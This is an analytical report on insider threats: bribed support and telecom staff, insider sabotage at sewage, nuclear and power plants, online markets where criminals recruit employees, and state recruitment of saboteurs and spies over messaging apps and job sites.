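Support workers need wide access because any customer may contact them. Someone answering Coinbase's emails has to be able to open the account of whoever writes in, whereas an engineer on a weapons project may need only that project's files. A company may give this wide access to new and badly paid staff without thinking of their jobs as sensitive.

There are also many junior staff. Suppose one employee in 100 would accept a certain bribe, and each decides independently. A team of five has about a 5% chance of including at least one such person. For a group of 226, the number TaskUs laid off in Indore, the chance is about 90%. Junior staff would therefore appear often in cases like these even if each were no easier to bribe than a manager.

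Low pay is the more common explanation. Sergio Garcia, who runs a cryptocurrency investigation company, told Weiss and Roberts that poorly paid support workers are "the weakest point in the chain" because they have an economic reason to accept bribes. A $5,000 bribe is less than a month's salary for someone earning $70,000 a year, but more than eight months' pay for someone earning $600 a month.

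The inequality used earlier for the $70,000 employee gives a similar result. If the losses from prison and a lost career fall in proportion to income, a support worker earning $600 a month faces an expected loss of only about $20,000 from the same 10% chance of detection.

| Employee | Expected loss from detection | Moral reluctance | Smallest bribe worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $70,000 a year | $200,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
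| Earns $600 a month, fears prison and a ruined career | $20,000 | $25,000 | $45,000 |
| Earns $600 a month, expects only to lose six months' pay | $360 | $25,000 | $25,360 |

The last row describes someone who thinks that no prosecutor in another country will pursue them and that they can find a similar job within six months. Almost nothing except their own scruples then deters them. These numbers are invented, and the moral cost is the least certain, since someone earning $600 a month might need much less money to overcome the same reluctance. But an employer of such workers probably gains more from making them care about the customers, or from convincing them that prosecution is likely, than from a modest pay rise. A rise of $100 a month would add only $60 to the expected loss in the last row.

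The cases are only limited evidence that low wages are to blame. Like the PERSEREC database, they leave out everyone who refused, so they can't show whether better-paid staff refused more often. TaskUs's wages were low by American standards but exceeded India's GDP per person, according to Weiss and Roberts. AT&T's employees worked in a suburb of Seattle, where wages were presumably far higher, and Fahd still recruited several of them.

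Not all of the insiders were contractors. Fahd's recruits worked for AT&T itself, and the police say the suspects in the Caixa case recruited bank employees. Coinbase is the only clear example of outsourced staff with low pay and wide access. Roque's employment status is uncertain, because Correio Braziliense's *O maior ataque hacker da história do país* (2025) describes him as an outsourced worker, while C&M said only that he had worked there since 2022.

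Outsourcing adds a difficulty because two companies each hold part of what one employer would normally know. Coinbase could see which records a support worker opened, while TaskUs was better placed to notice that the same worker had money problems or that those problems had suddenly ended. Unless the companies share this information, each may see behaviour that looks innocent by itself.

In Brazil, the banks that lost reserves were even further removed from Roque, whose password helped the thieves. They did not employ him, probably had no say in hiring him and could not have known that he had met a stranger in a bar. If Correio Braziliense is right that he was outsourced, there were two companies between him and the banks.

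## Insiders in power, water and nuclear plants

The criminals who bought a password from João Roque, the Brazilian IT worker, made money from it within months. A login for a pumping station is much harder to profit from, because breaking a machine earns the attacker nothing. That may be one reason so few cases are known of outsiders bribing utility staff to damage a plant. Of the four cases in the table, only the fraud at Eskom, South Africa's state power company, was clearly about money, and it involved stealing electricity, not damaging equipment.

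| Case | Insider | Motive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy Shire, Australia, 2000 | Former site supervisor for a contractor | Grievance | Sewage spill; two-year sentence |
| Natanz, Iran, 2007 (as reported) | Engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence | Unknown | Delay to Iran's nuclear programme |
| Doel-4, Belgium, 2014 | Unidentified employee or subcontractor | Unknown | Reactor out of service for over four months |
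| Eskom, South Africa, disclosed in 2024 | Staff suspected of helping criminals | Presumably money | Illegal electricity tokens produced in bulk |

### The Maroochy sewage spill

Vitek Boden spent about two years supervising the installation of a computerised sewerage system in Maroochy Shire, Queensland. He worked for a contractor, Hunter Watertech, and never for the shire council. He resigned in December 1999 after a disagreement with the firm, and the council turned him down for a job the next month. Abrams and Weiss write in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that he decided to get even with both. Between February and April 2000, he used equipment he had stolen from Hunter Watertech to interfere with the pumping stations at least 46 times.

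About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel, roughly half an hour's flow for a shire that treated some 35 million litres a day. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the cost at A$176,000 for the council and more than A$500,000 for Hunter Watertech.

Staff at first blamed the faults on poor installation, and the system kept no log that could have corrected this mistake. Hunter Watertech began recording radio traffic in February, and by 16 March its engineers were sure that a person was causing the faults. The spill came ten days later. Police stopped Boden's car on 23 April and found the equipment. Abrams and Weiss call the stop a coincidence in their summary, but their fuller account says he was already under surveillance. Even after his arrest, the number of faults did not return to normal until October.

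A jury convicted Boden on 30 counts. An appeal court set aside six of the convictions in 2002 but left his two-year sentence in place, according to Queensland Judgments, an online collection of court decisions.

Boden acted without being recruited, but a recruiter would have found his position useful. He had a grudge, detailed knowledge of the system and equipment that worked with it, and he no longer had an employer monitoring him. Idaho National Laboratory suggests that support staff could have noticed the missing equipment and had a warning before the first fault.

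### The unsolved sabotage at Doel-4

On 5 August 2014, someone deliberately drained the lubricating oil from a steam turbine at Belgium's Doel nuclear power station, and the reactor supplying the steam, Doel-4, shut down automatically. The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that investigators blamed an employee or subcontractor who had a legitimate reason to be in the area. They could not identify the person, partly because the plant had no cameras in the right places.

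After seven years, the investigating magistrate closed the Doel 4 inquiry without charging anyone. Federal prosecutors were left to decide whether the evidence against certain people justified a trial. Electrabel, the operator, says in *Doel 4* that the person responsible could not be identified.

VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* gives an estimate of €30 million for repairs, and Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) reports that Electrabel could lose €40 million a month in income. The reactor restarted on 19 December, about four and a half months after the sabotage, so the total cost may have been around €210 million, comparable to what AT&T lost over several years of bribery.

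Investigators considered terrorism, but a grievance or a bribe would fit the known facts equally well. Without a suspect, the case is not evidence for or against the idea that outsiders pay people to sabotage power stations.

### Fraud and corruption at Eskom

Eskom sells prepaid electricity as tokens, which are codes that customers enter into their meters. MyBroadband's *Eskom prepaid electricity system breached* (2024) reported that someone had used the company's vending system to generate illegal tokens in bulk, and that Eskom suspected some of its own staff. Like the phone unlocks that Muhammad Fahd bought from AT&T employees, the tokens cost an insider almost nothing to produce, and many people would want to buy them at a low price.

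By September 2025, Eskom was saying that staff had colluded with criminals and that it had largely resolved the breach (Mawson, 2025, *Eskom makes gains in containing electricity breach*). In January 2026, it said it had found no new breaches (SAnews, 2026, *'No new breaches' on Eskom vending system*). Both assurances come from Eskom itself, which has an obvious interest in giving them.

Prosecutors have also charged two employees at Eskom's Hendrina power station with fraud, corruption and money laundering. One was the maintenance manager and the other worked in safety risk management, according to the Special Investigating Unit's *SIU welcomes the court appearance of two Eskom officials*. Both jobs could affect the condition of the plant, but neither employee is charged with sabotage.

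### The engineer at Natanz

The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant has published two accounts of how the Stuxnet malware got into Iran's Natanz nuclear complex in 2007, and they differ on who took it in. In the earlier account, which the trade magazine Computable summarises, the Dutch intelligence service AIVD spent years winning over an Iranian engineer. A front company then gave him cover to enter the site as a mechanic.

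In 2024 the newspaper instead named a Dutchman, Erik van Sabben. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) says that the AIVD recruited him in 2005 and that he did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife with family there. These ties help explain how he could get access, but not why he agreed to use it. He died in a motorbike crash two years after the operation.

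The newspaper interviewed dozens of people for the second version, including 19 from the Dutch intelligence services, but its changed account of something as basic as the man's identity is a reason for caution. Official sources have not settled the matter. The Dutch parliament's intelligence committee (CIVD) held an extra meeting about the story on 18 January 2024 and saw no reason to ask more questions, but its *Annual report 2024* (2025) still calls the AIVD's involvement "alleged".

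Van Sabben may not have fully understood what he was doing. Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) reports that de Volkskrant found neither he nor the AIVD knew the specifics of the operation. Hiding a task's purpose from an insider reduces their moral qualms, which can make the task much easier to accept.

### Why so few bribes are known

For criminals, the best explanation is probably lack of profit. They seem able to find staff who will help when a utility has something they can sell, as Eskom did. Nuclear material is another example, and Bunn and Sagan (2014) say in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of it whose circumstances are known. But they mention no outsider paying an employee in the nuclear sabotage cases they describe.

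Secrecy also makes security incidents hard to count. Nuclear operators routinely tell one another about accidents and near misses, but Bunn and Sagan found no comparable system for security incidents, so the true number may be much higher than the few famous cases suggest. In one study, the American nuclear regulator counted 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, or between four and five a year, and attributed most of them to insiders.

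Governments have other reasons to sabotage a power station, and they are better at keeping it secret. The first version of the Natanz story took 12 years to come out. A government might also recruit someone at a power station and ask them to do nothing until a war, leaving no incident to investigate before then.

Nobody can tell from public sources how many attempts there have been. Fewer people may have tried to bribe utility workers than phone company staff, so the small number of known cases doesn't show that utility workers are harder to bribe.

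### Bunn and Sagan's ten lessons

Bunn and Sagan, two specialists in nuclear security, looked for lessons in insider cases from several industries as well as from armies and intelligence agencies. They present them as ten mistakes for managers to avoid:

1. Assuming that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations.
2. Expecting background checks to solve the problem.
3. Trusting staff to recognise and report warning signs.
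4. Treating conspiracies between insiders as impossible.
5. Relying on a single protective measure.
6. Ignoring workplace culture and disgruntled employees.
7. Forgetting that insiders may know the security measures and their weaknesses.
8. Assuming that people follow the security rules.
9. Worrying only about insiders who intend harm.
10. Concentrating on prevention and neglecting plans to limit the damage.

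Sharif Mobley's case illustrates the third mistake. Between 2002 and 2008 he did maintenance work and carried supplies at five American nuclear power plants, where he was allowed to move around unescorted except in the most sensitive areas. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told some members of his union to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of his fellow union members did. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. Bunn and Sagan report no harm to any of the plants.

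They also cite a study of computer sabotage in critical infrastructure, in which 97% of the insiders had caused concern among supervisors or colleagues beforehand. Employers therefore often had warning signs to act on, although the study, like the studies of convicted spies, covers only offenders.

The warning about conspiracies is perhaps the most useful for utilities, because many nuclear security systems are designed to stop only a single insider. In a survey that Bunn and Sagan cite, no nuclear security expert rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Yet such groups accounted for about 10% of the crimes in one database of thefts and attacks at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Fahd's recruits at AT&T brought in their own colleagues, and a recruiter at a power station could presumably try the same.

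Some other mistakes come from alarm fatigue. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, an American site that stores weapons-grade uranium. They set off several alarms, but the guards were used to false ones and did not check at first. An insider at such a site would know which alarms people ignore.

Bunn and Sagan choose their cases to illustrate failures and do not compare them with organisations that made the same mistakes and came to no harm. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much disgruntlement adds to the risk of a very serious act, such as stealing nuclear material. Their advice is still sensible, because most of it is cheap compared with the losses at Doel. For example, they say that dealing with complaints and bullying bosses is neither very difficult nor very expensive.

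### What one employee can and cannot do

Someone with a login can usually give a machine the same commands as its operators. In a large plant, separate protective equipment should shut the machine down if a command, mistake or fault takes it outside safe limits. An employee who can use the control system may have no access to that equipment. At Doel, the reactor shut down automatically, and the regulator said the incident had not affected the safety of workers or the public, according to World Nuclear News' *'Significant damage' to Doel 4 turbine*.

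Whoever drained the turbine's oil needed physical access to the right place, but no login. The damage lasted because the turbine was a single large machine that took months to repair, even with 600 people working on it. Lasting harm to a plant usually depends on reaching equipment of this kind, and a stolen password alone may not be enough to do that.

Sabotage also requires knowledge of the system. Witnesses at Boden's trial said that whoever was responsible knew the sewerage system in more detail than even the council's technical staff were likely to. The Natanz operation needed more than a person inside. Computable reports that five countries took part, and that Germany supplied information about the systems that controlled the centrifuges. A small group that bribed one engineer would still need to find that sort of expertise.

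Staff can often take over by hand when they no longer trust the computers, though this does not always work. In Maroochy, the council sent workers to operate pumps manually, but the system had 142 pumping stations spread over a large area, and they did not prevent the March overflow. Manual control is probably easier at a single power station, where the crew is already on site.

Shift work also limits an insider. Someone who works 40 hours a week is absent more than three-quarters of the time, when other crews can notice and correct a problem, but only if it is visible. In 2012 somebody apparently tampered with a backup generator at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California. The plant was shut down, so the tampering had no immediate effect, but the generator would have failed if the plant had needed it.

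Spare equipment and frequent tests reduce this danger. Suppose that a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years on average and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start 2% of the time. If an insider secretly disables one and staff test it every month, the chance that the plant loses all power before they discover the sabotage is at most about 1 in 12,000. With a yearly test, it rises to 1 in 1,000. This calculation uses invented numbers and applies only if the outside power fails by coincidence. Several insiders working together might not have to wait for a chance outage, which is why Bunn and Sagan want plants to prepare for small groups.

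They add that the steps for limiting severe sabotage at a nuclear plant are largely the same as those for a severe accident: restore electric power quickly, keep the fuel under water and contain any radioactive release. The operator of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant had prepared poorly before the 2011 disaster because its response plan treated a severe accident as practically unthinkable. Better preparation would have helped whether the cause was an earthquake or a saboteur, and staff would not have needed to know which.

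## The online market for employees who will sell access

Public records contain few cases of outsiders bribing power-station staff, and criminals who look for insiders in the online market also seem to have little interest in energy companies. TrendAI's *What Cybercriminals Look For in Corporate Insiders*, published in August 2026 after two years of observation, describes industry and energy as apparently the least targeted sector. Most of the recruiting in that sector concerned petrol stations, where criminals wanted staff to let them fit card skimmers to payment terminals. TrendAI is part of the security company Trend Micro and, like the other firms that study this market, sells protection against it.

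### How buyers and sellers meet

On forums and messaging apps, buyers advertise for staff at a particular company or in a particular kind of job. Employees, or people claiming to be employees, advertise what they can do. Brokers connect the two for a fee. Some buyers also pay a bonus to anyone who introduces a suitable colleague, much as Muhammad Fahd paid his first recruits at AT&T to do.

Some sellers offer a finished job instead of access, so the customer never has to deal with the insider. TrendAI found fixed prices for services such as restoring a banned social media account, and brokers who take a percentage of each fraudulent refund. It thinks the most valuable insiders are those who can approve something, such as a payment or an account recovery, because an outsider with a stolen password could not do this as convincingly.

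*Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises the security company Intel 471's study of 85 records. Of these, 45 involved recruitment, 15 were claims to have an insider's access or abilities, and 12 were advertisements for services that depended on an insider. Some recruiters wanted people who would apply for a job at a chosen company and misuse it once hired, which would make them planted insiders.

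The market is not new, although TrendAI describes it as having recently become mature and organised. A researcher told Fortune (2017) that the trade in inside information was thriving and that sites could charge one bitcoin, then about $950, for membership.

### How many adverts there are

Estimates of the market's size differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins* reports that Intel 471 counted 41 insider-related posts in 2025, while Flashpoint's *Insider Threats* (2026) gives a total of 91,321 for the same year. ITPro's *Cyber criminals recruiting insiders at specific organizations* reports that NordStellar found 25 unique posts seeking employees, mostly at social media or cryptocurrency companies.

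The firms count different things. Flashpoint's total includes general discussion and repeated posts, as shown by the single-month figures in its *Insider Threat Report* for October 2026.

| What Flashpoint counted in October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All insider-related posts | 9,731 |
| Unique posts | 927 |
| Posts its analysts considered notable | 15 |

Seven of the 15 notable posts sought insiders and eight advertised their services. The analysts could not verify any of these claims independently.

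Even one firm's figures can be hard to compare over time. Flashpoint gives a monthly average of 1,162 posts for 2025, although 91,321 posts in a year would be about 7,600 a month. The average may count only the 12,783 posts that Flashpoint called notable that year, because it matches that total spread over the 11 months its industry data cover. If it does, "notable" had a much stricter meaning by October 2026, when only 15 posts qualified, and a reader who compared 1,162 with 15 would wrongly conclude that the market had almost disappeared.

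The firms also disagree about which industries criminals want most. Transport came first in Intel 471's 85 records, with 19 mentions, followed by technology with 17 and telecoms with 15. Retail came first in Flashpoint's October 2026 data, with 192 unique posts, ahead of telecoms with 108. But Flashpoint has no transport category and put 428 posts under "Other", so the difference may come from how the firms label industries. Telecoms ranks high in both, probably because a phone company employee can move a victim's number to a criminal's SIM card, known as a SIM swap, which gives the criminal the victim's login codes.

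Government insiders are the scarcest, according to TrendAI, which suggests that buyers may doubt such offers, demand may be limited, or recruiting may happen in private. Intel 471 also warns that much recruitment has moved to private channels. Public counts therefore miss an unknown number of real approaches, and they also include many repeats and false claims.

Recruiters made the first approach to insiders at AT&T and at C&M Software in Brazil. As far as is known, none of the best-documented recruits answered an advert, so public adverts may be only a small part of how criminals find insiders.

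### Advertised prices

The prices in the table come from Check Point's *Cyber Criminals Are Recruiting Insiders in Banks, Telecoms, and Tech*, published in December 2025, and from TrendAI's full report, as given in ITPro's *'The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore'*.

| What the advert concerned | Advertised price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One-off access or specific information | $3,000–15,000 | Check Point |
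| Help with SIM swaps | $10,000–15,000 | Check Point |
| Insiders at cloud computing providers | Up to $10,000 | Check Point |
| Customs checks or interference with shipments | $500–5,000 | Check Point |
| Insiders at Russian tax offices | $1,000 a week | Check Point |
| Lifting a ban on a social media account | $1,000–7,000 | ITPro |
| A courier employee who can upload tracking data | $1,000 a day | ITPro |
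| A login to a government-linked platform | A few hundred dollars | ITPro |

Check Point does not say how many adverts its ranges come from, and advertised prices do not show what anyone paid. A buyer can promise $15,000 without intending to pay it, and a seller who asks too much may leave the advert up. João Roque, the C&M Software employee, said he sold his login for about $900, well below Check Point's usual range. One of Fahd's recruits at AT&T received far more over five years.

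Buyers who only need a way into a network can also buy access to one that has already been hacked, which probably helps to keep down the prices employees can charge. Trend Micro (2020) found criminals selling access to hacked corporate networks, at up to $10,000 for the largest American companies. This access is a weaker substitute for an employee who can approve a payment, so it may do less to limit the price of that employee's help.

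None of the invented employees in the earlier examples would accept even $15,000, because the least any of them would take was $25,360. People who accept such offers presumably have fewer scruples than those examples assumed, or think they will never be caught.

TrendAI expects demand to grow for employees of AI companies who could copy model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. TrendAI would benefit if AI companies took this forecast seriously.

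### Has one Briton in eight sold a login?

The widely repeated claim that one in eight Britons has sold a company login or knows someone who has comes from Cifas, a British fraud-prevention organisation. According to Cifas' *A fifth of UK employees admit to ‘moonlighting’ for a competitor* (2025), the July 2025 survey covered 2,000 employees of companies with at least 1,000 staff, so it left out people who work for smaller firms or have no job.

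Respondents read five fictional scenarios and said whether each was justifiable and whether they or someone they knew had done something similar (Help Net Security, *Your coworker might be selling company logins, and thinks it’s fine*). In the scenario about logins, the seller believed the buyer would use the access once and do no harm (Heaton, *Insider fraud is mostly the people you already hired*). Thirteen per cent said they or someone they knew had done something similar.

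Cifas has described the result in several incompatible ways. Its 2025 announcement says that 13% "admit to sharing" logins for money. The headline of Cifas' *One in eight workers (13%) admit to selling company logins* (2026) describes them all as sellers, but the text below it says that, in the past 12 months, they had either sold a login to a former colleague or knew someone who had. Cifas' *What Happens When Fraud Tempts UK Workers?* gives the figure as "An eighth (18%)". An eighth is 12.5%, so 18% is probably a misprint for 13%. Hale's *'These findings aren't isolated incidents'* repeated the mistake, turning the figure into one-fifth of workers who "have actually sold" company information.

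The words "or know someone who has" make an enormous difference. Suppose that every respondent would know if any of 20 colleagues had sold a login. If the true share of sellers is s, the share who answer yes is:

1 − (1 − s)²¹

This comes to 13% when s is about 0.7%, or one employee in 150. The number 20 is invented, and respondents may have hidden their own sales, but the survey result is consistent with sales of access being quite rare.

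Three-quarters of respondents said that selling a login was completely unjustified, yet 81% of business owners called it justifiable. A survey of large companies' employees probably included very few business owners, and some of them may have answered carelessly. The 2026 question also described the buyer as a former colleague. Someone who would sell a login to a former colleague might refuse a criminal, so 13% is not an estimate of how many employees would accept a recruiter's offer.

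### Mistrust between buyers and sellers

A buyer cannot easily tell whether a seller really works for the company. Suppose working access is worth $12,000 to a buyer, but only one seller in three is genuine. A buyer who has to pay in advance would lose money on average by offering more than $4,000. A real employee who wants $6,000 for taking the risk will leave the market, while a fraudster will accept any price. The share of frauds then rises, and buyers have reason to offer even less.

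The employee, in turn, worries that the buyer won't pay after getting the login. If they think the chance of payment is only 50%, an offer of $15,000 is worth $7,500 to them, but the risk of prison or dismissal is the same. For the poorly paid support worker in the earlier example, the smallest bribe worth accepting would double to about $50,700.

The buyer may also be an undercover police officer, a risk that volunteer spies face too. Sellers take a further risk when they prove that an offer is genuine, because the proof can identify them, as it identified Nathan Laatsch of the Defense Intelligence Agency.

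Criminals try to reduce these risks with escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. Intel 471 also found staged payments and demands for verification, and TrendAI found guarantors who vouch for a deal. But both sides must trust the third party, who could keep the money or be working for the police. Escrow also doesn't protect employees from being caught by their employer.

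The market probably works best for small, repeated jobs. A customer can see at once whether a banned account is working again, and a seller with regular customers has a reason to keep them. Access to a bank's network is harder to check before use, and the buyer may need it only once. Mistrust may therefore limit large, one-off deals much more than account recoveries and refunds.

### The offer to a BBC reporter

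In July 2025 a stranger using the name Syndicate messaged Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, and offered him 15% of any ransom if he gave a gang access to his work computer. Tidy consulted a senior editor and kept the conversation going to see how such deals work. His article *'You'll never need to work again'* describes how the stranger raised the offer to 25% of a ransom that the stranger thought could reach tens of millions.

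The stranger claimed to recruit for Medusa, a group that lets other criminals use its ransomware in their own attacks. Tidy replied that he could be dealing with children or someone trying to entrap him. To reassure him, the stranger offered to deposit half a bitcoin, then worth about $55,000, through a criminal forum. Tidy's promised quarter of even a $20 million ransom would be $5 million, so the deposit would have guaranteed only about 1% of it. Tidy never tested whether the money existed.

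Tidy did not have high-level access to the BBC's systems, though the gang seems to have assumed he did, and it may not have realised that he was a journalist. The stranger claimed that other employees had helped the gang attack a British healthcare company and an American emergency-services provider. Tidy does not confirm either claim, and a recruiter has a reason to exaggerate how often employees agree to help.

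After three days Tidy began to stall, planning to consult the BBC's security staff on the Monday. The gang lost patience and bombarded his phone with requests to approve a login, hoping he would accept one by mistake. He called the security team, which disconnected him from every BBC system as a precaution. The stranger apologised that evening and said the offer was still open, then disappeared after Tidy stopped replying.

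The BBC's response depended on Tidy's willingness to call, not on working out who the stranger was or whether the offer was real. An employee who had been seriously considering the money might have been too embarrassed to call, even when the gang switched from bribery to trickery.

### The CrowdStrike screenshots

In November 2025 a gang called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters published pictures of internal screens at CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company. According to Arghire's *CrowdStrike Insider Helped Hackers Falsely Claim System Breach*, the gang first presented them as proof that it had hacked CrowdStrike through a supplier. CrowdStrike said that an insider had shared pictures of his screen, that it had dismissed him the previous month, and that nobody had breached its systems. It had also passed the case to the police. Arghire says it is unclear whether the man was an employee or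 a contractor.

Members of the gang said they had offered him $25,000 for access to the network (Paganini (2025), in *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers*). They claimed to have received authentication cookies, which are small files that keep a user logged in, but said CrowdStrike had already cut off his access. They also tried and failed to buy the company's reports about hackers, including some about themselves.

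Arghire reports that the hackers claimed to have paid the $25,000, Paganini reports only an offer, and CrowdStrike's statement does not mention money. If the hackers did pay, they spent more than the usual maximum Check Point reports and got little besides pictures. They could still use the pictures to claim a successful hack, and another criminal looking to buy access could not easily have told that the claim was false.

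## Recruiting strangers in bulk over messaging apps

Russia and Iran have been much less selective than the criminals who advertise for insiders. They have used the messaging app Telegram to offer paid tasks to strangers, most of whom had no special access. Chinese intelligence officers have worked mainly through professional networking and job sites, where people say what they do for a living.

Most of the people Russia and Iran hire this way are disposable. They do one task or a few, often without knowing who is paying, and the recruiter loses very little if they are arrested.

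### Russia's hired saboteurs

*Russia's Crime Terror Nexus*, a 2025 report by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and the think tank GLOBSEC, linked 110 incidents in Europe to Moscow, mostly arson and vandalism. Attackers carried out 89 and authorities foiled 21. The true success rate is probably lower than 89 in 110, because foiled plots are easier to keep secret than fires. The typical recruit was a Russian-speaking man in his thirties from a post-Soviet country, with little money. At least 35 of the 131 people the researchers identified had a criminal past.

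ICCT's 2026 update, *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus*, added 41 incidents, bringing the total to 151. The Insider reports that the number of identified perpetrators had risen to 172. Since some attacks involved several people, investigators have probably identified nobody for many others.

Poland had 31 of the incidents, more than any other country. Its Internal Security Agency, the ABW, opened 69 espionage investigations in 2024 and 2025, as many as in the previous 33 years combined, according to Polskie Radio. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the ABW has detained 62 people, and 82 have faced charges. These totals include spying for Belarus and China, and do not show how many people were convicted.

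Much of the recruiting begins with an advert for easy work. The Insider's *Telegram recruiters seek saboteurs in EU countries* reports that the news outlet Vot Tak counted more than 20 million adverts with concealed offers of sabotage work in Telegram job chats between January and June 2026. Many of these posts are presumably repeats. UNN's *Russia recruits agents in the EU via Telegram, WhatsApp, and Discord* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence later gave the same figure, but the agency may have taken it from Vot Tak.

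Vot Tak's journalists posed as job seekers. One recruiter offered $1,500 for burning a NATO vehicle in Lithuania, and another offered $3,000 for burning a Ukrainian organisation's office in Latvia. Recruiters wanted video proof, and UNN says they pay only after confirming the job is done.

Recruits fare much worse than recruiters. The Week's *The secret lives of Russian saboteurs* describes a man known as Serhiy S., who was desperate for money when a recruiter found him on Telegram. He was to photograph shopping centres and industrial estates in the Polish city of Wrocław, then set fire to a suitable one for $4,000. He never started the fire but still received an eight-year sentence.

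Some recruits have to pass a test first. In January 2025 a Moldovan man working for Russian military intelligence burned a village shop in Estonia as a trial, then attacked a Tallinn restaurant named Slava Ukraina ("Glory to Ukraine"). He brought a cousin, who did not know Russia was involved. According to Jauns.lv's *Kas ir cilvēki, kuri izpilda Maskavas pasūtījumus?*, police caught both men in Italy. The recruit was sentenced to six and a half years in prison, and his cousin had to serve six months of a longer sentence.

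One recruiter can direct several people at once. ABW's *Śledztwo w sprawie aktów dywersji dokonywanych na terenie RP* says that a single Telegram moderator recruited the people the agency identified in a sabotage investigation covering Rzeszów, Warsaw, Łódź and other places.

### Iran's offers to Israelis

Prosecutors have indicted at least 60 Israelis since 2023 on charges of spying for Iran, according to IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran*, which draws on a CNN investigation. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, says that 25 Israelis and foreign residents were indicted in 2025 and that it thwarted 120 Iranian espionage incidents that year. It also says recruitment attempts rose by 400% from 2024.

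The recruiters send thousands of messages offering money for what look like routine jobs. A first task might be to photograph a product in a supermarket or spray graffiti. Later tasks can be far more serious. Prosecutors say one army reservist filmed military bases and the Shin Bet's headquarters, and that his handler then offered him about $33,000 to kill his own commander, which he did not do.

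Shalev (2026), in *שמעתם עליהם כשנעצרו בחשד לריגול בשירות איראן. מה קרה להם מאז*, reports that the great majority of these cases were still undecided after two years of arrests, though some people have received long prison sentences.

Iran sometimes pays recruits for false information. In April 2026 prosecutors indicted a young man who had allegedly received more than 76,900 shekels (over $20,000) after a contact in a Telegram group asked whether he would do illegal work. He falsely claimed to have served in military intelligence. According to Sada El-Balad's *التجسس لصالح إيران.. اعتقال إسرائيليين زورا وثائق استخباراتية عن تل أبيب وطهران*, a second man then used AI to forge two documents about supposed Israeli and American plans to attack Iran.

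The handler also seems to have tried intimidation. i24NEWS's *Israel arrests two citizens over alleged Iran espionage recruitment plot* reports that the main suspect's relatives received threatening messages, but he stayed in touch with the handler anyway. The second man was arrested after the first allegedly told investigators about him. A recruit who brings in helpers saves the recruiter some work, but the recruit and the helpers can then expose one another.

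### Chinese recruiters on networking and job sites

TechRadar's *MI5 claims Chinese spies are using LinkedIn to steal Western secrets* reports that in 2023 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said Chinese spies had contacted more than 20,000 people through networking sites. HSToday's *MI5 Warns of Spies using LinkedIn to Trick Staff Into Spilling Secrets* gives an earlier MI5 figure of at least 10,000 British nationals over five years. The earlier figure covered all hostile states, so the difference does not mean that Chinese approaches doubled.

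The warnings continued in November 2025, when MI5 alerted members of Parliament and their staff to two online headhunter profiles that it linked to Chinese intelligence, according to the UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK*.

In June 2026, the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint bulletin, *Safeguarding Our Secrets*. It describes fake consultancies that advertise for defence or foreign-policy analysts and rank applicants by their likely access to sensitive information. Successful applicants write a trial report, then learn that the client wants more privileged information. They receive between a few hundred and several thousand dollars per report. James Fondren's Chinese contact paid him within this range.

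The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* says there have been thousands of these adverts, and that recruiters are increasingly waiting for people to apply instead of writing to them first. Employers can expect to hear less about this kind of recruitment, because an employee who gets an odd message from a stranger has something to report, but one who scrolls past a job advert does not, and one who applies may not want the employer to know they are looking for work. China's foreign ministry called the allegations entirely fabricated.

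The bulletin says that some recruits have been prosecuted or have lost their jobs or security clearances, but gives no numbers. Convictions would be a poor measure anyway, because they depend partly on what governments are willing to say in court. For example, PBS reports that a British prosecution over alleged Chinese spying collapsed. The chief prosecutor said the government had refused to testify that China was a threat to national security at the time of the alleged offences.

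### How many people agree

The three campaigns have produced large counts of approaches and much smaller counts of people caught.

| Campaign | Approaches | People identified or charged |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, in Europe | More than 20 million adverts, January to June 2026 | 172 identified in incidents since 2022 |
| Iran, in Israel | Thousands of messages | At least 60 indicted since 2023 |
| China, by MI5's count | More than 20,000 people by 2023 | No published total |

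Nobody can calculate an acceptance rate from these figures. One person may see the same advert hundreds of times, and the Russian counts cover different periods. Some recruits joined through someone they knew, as the cousin in Tallinn did, and the figures exclude recruits who have never been caught.

The reporting rate is equally uncertain. None of the agencies has published the share of people approached who told an employer or the police.

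### Whether the method has produced insiders

Setting fire to a shop doesn't require a pass or password, and very few of the people Russia and Iran have hired in bulk had the kind of access that criminals bought at AT&T and C&M Software. There seems to be no public case in which either country, through mass recruitment, found someone who then misused a bank's or phone company's systems.

The closest case in industry is an engineer at Haifa Chemicals whom Israeli authorities accuse of contacting Iranians and offering them information, according to Sada El-Balad's *شبكة تجسس إيرانية داخل إسرائيل*. Another Israeli allegedly photographed a power station in Tel Aviv, which someone could do without working there.

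Better evidence comes from the armed forces. Prosecutors say a reservist in Israel's Iron Dome missile-defence system gave Iran the location of a battery for about $1,000 in cryptocurrency. The young man with the forged plans allegedly received many times that, though his payments may also have covered other tasks.

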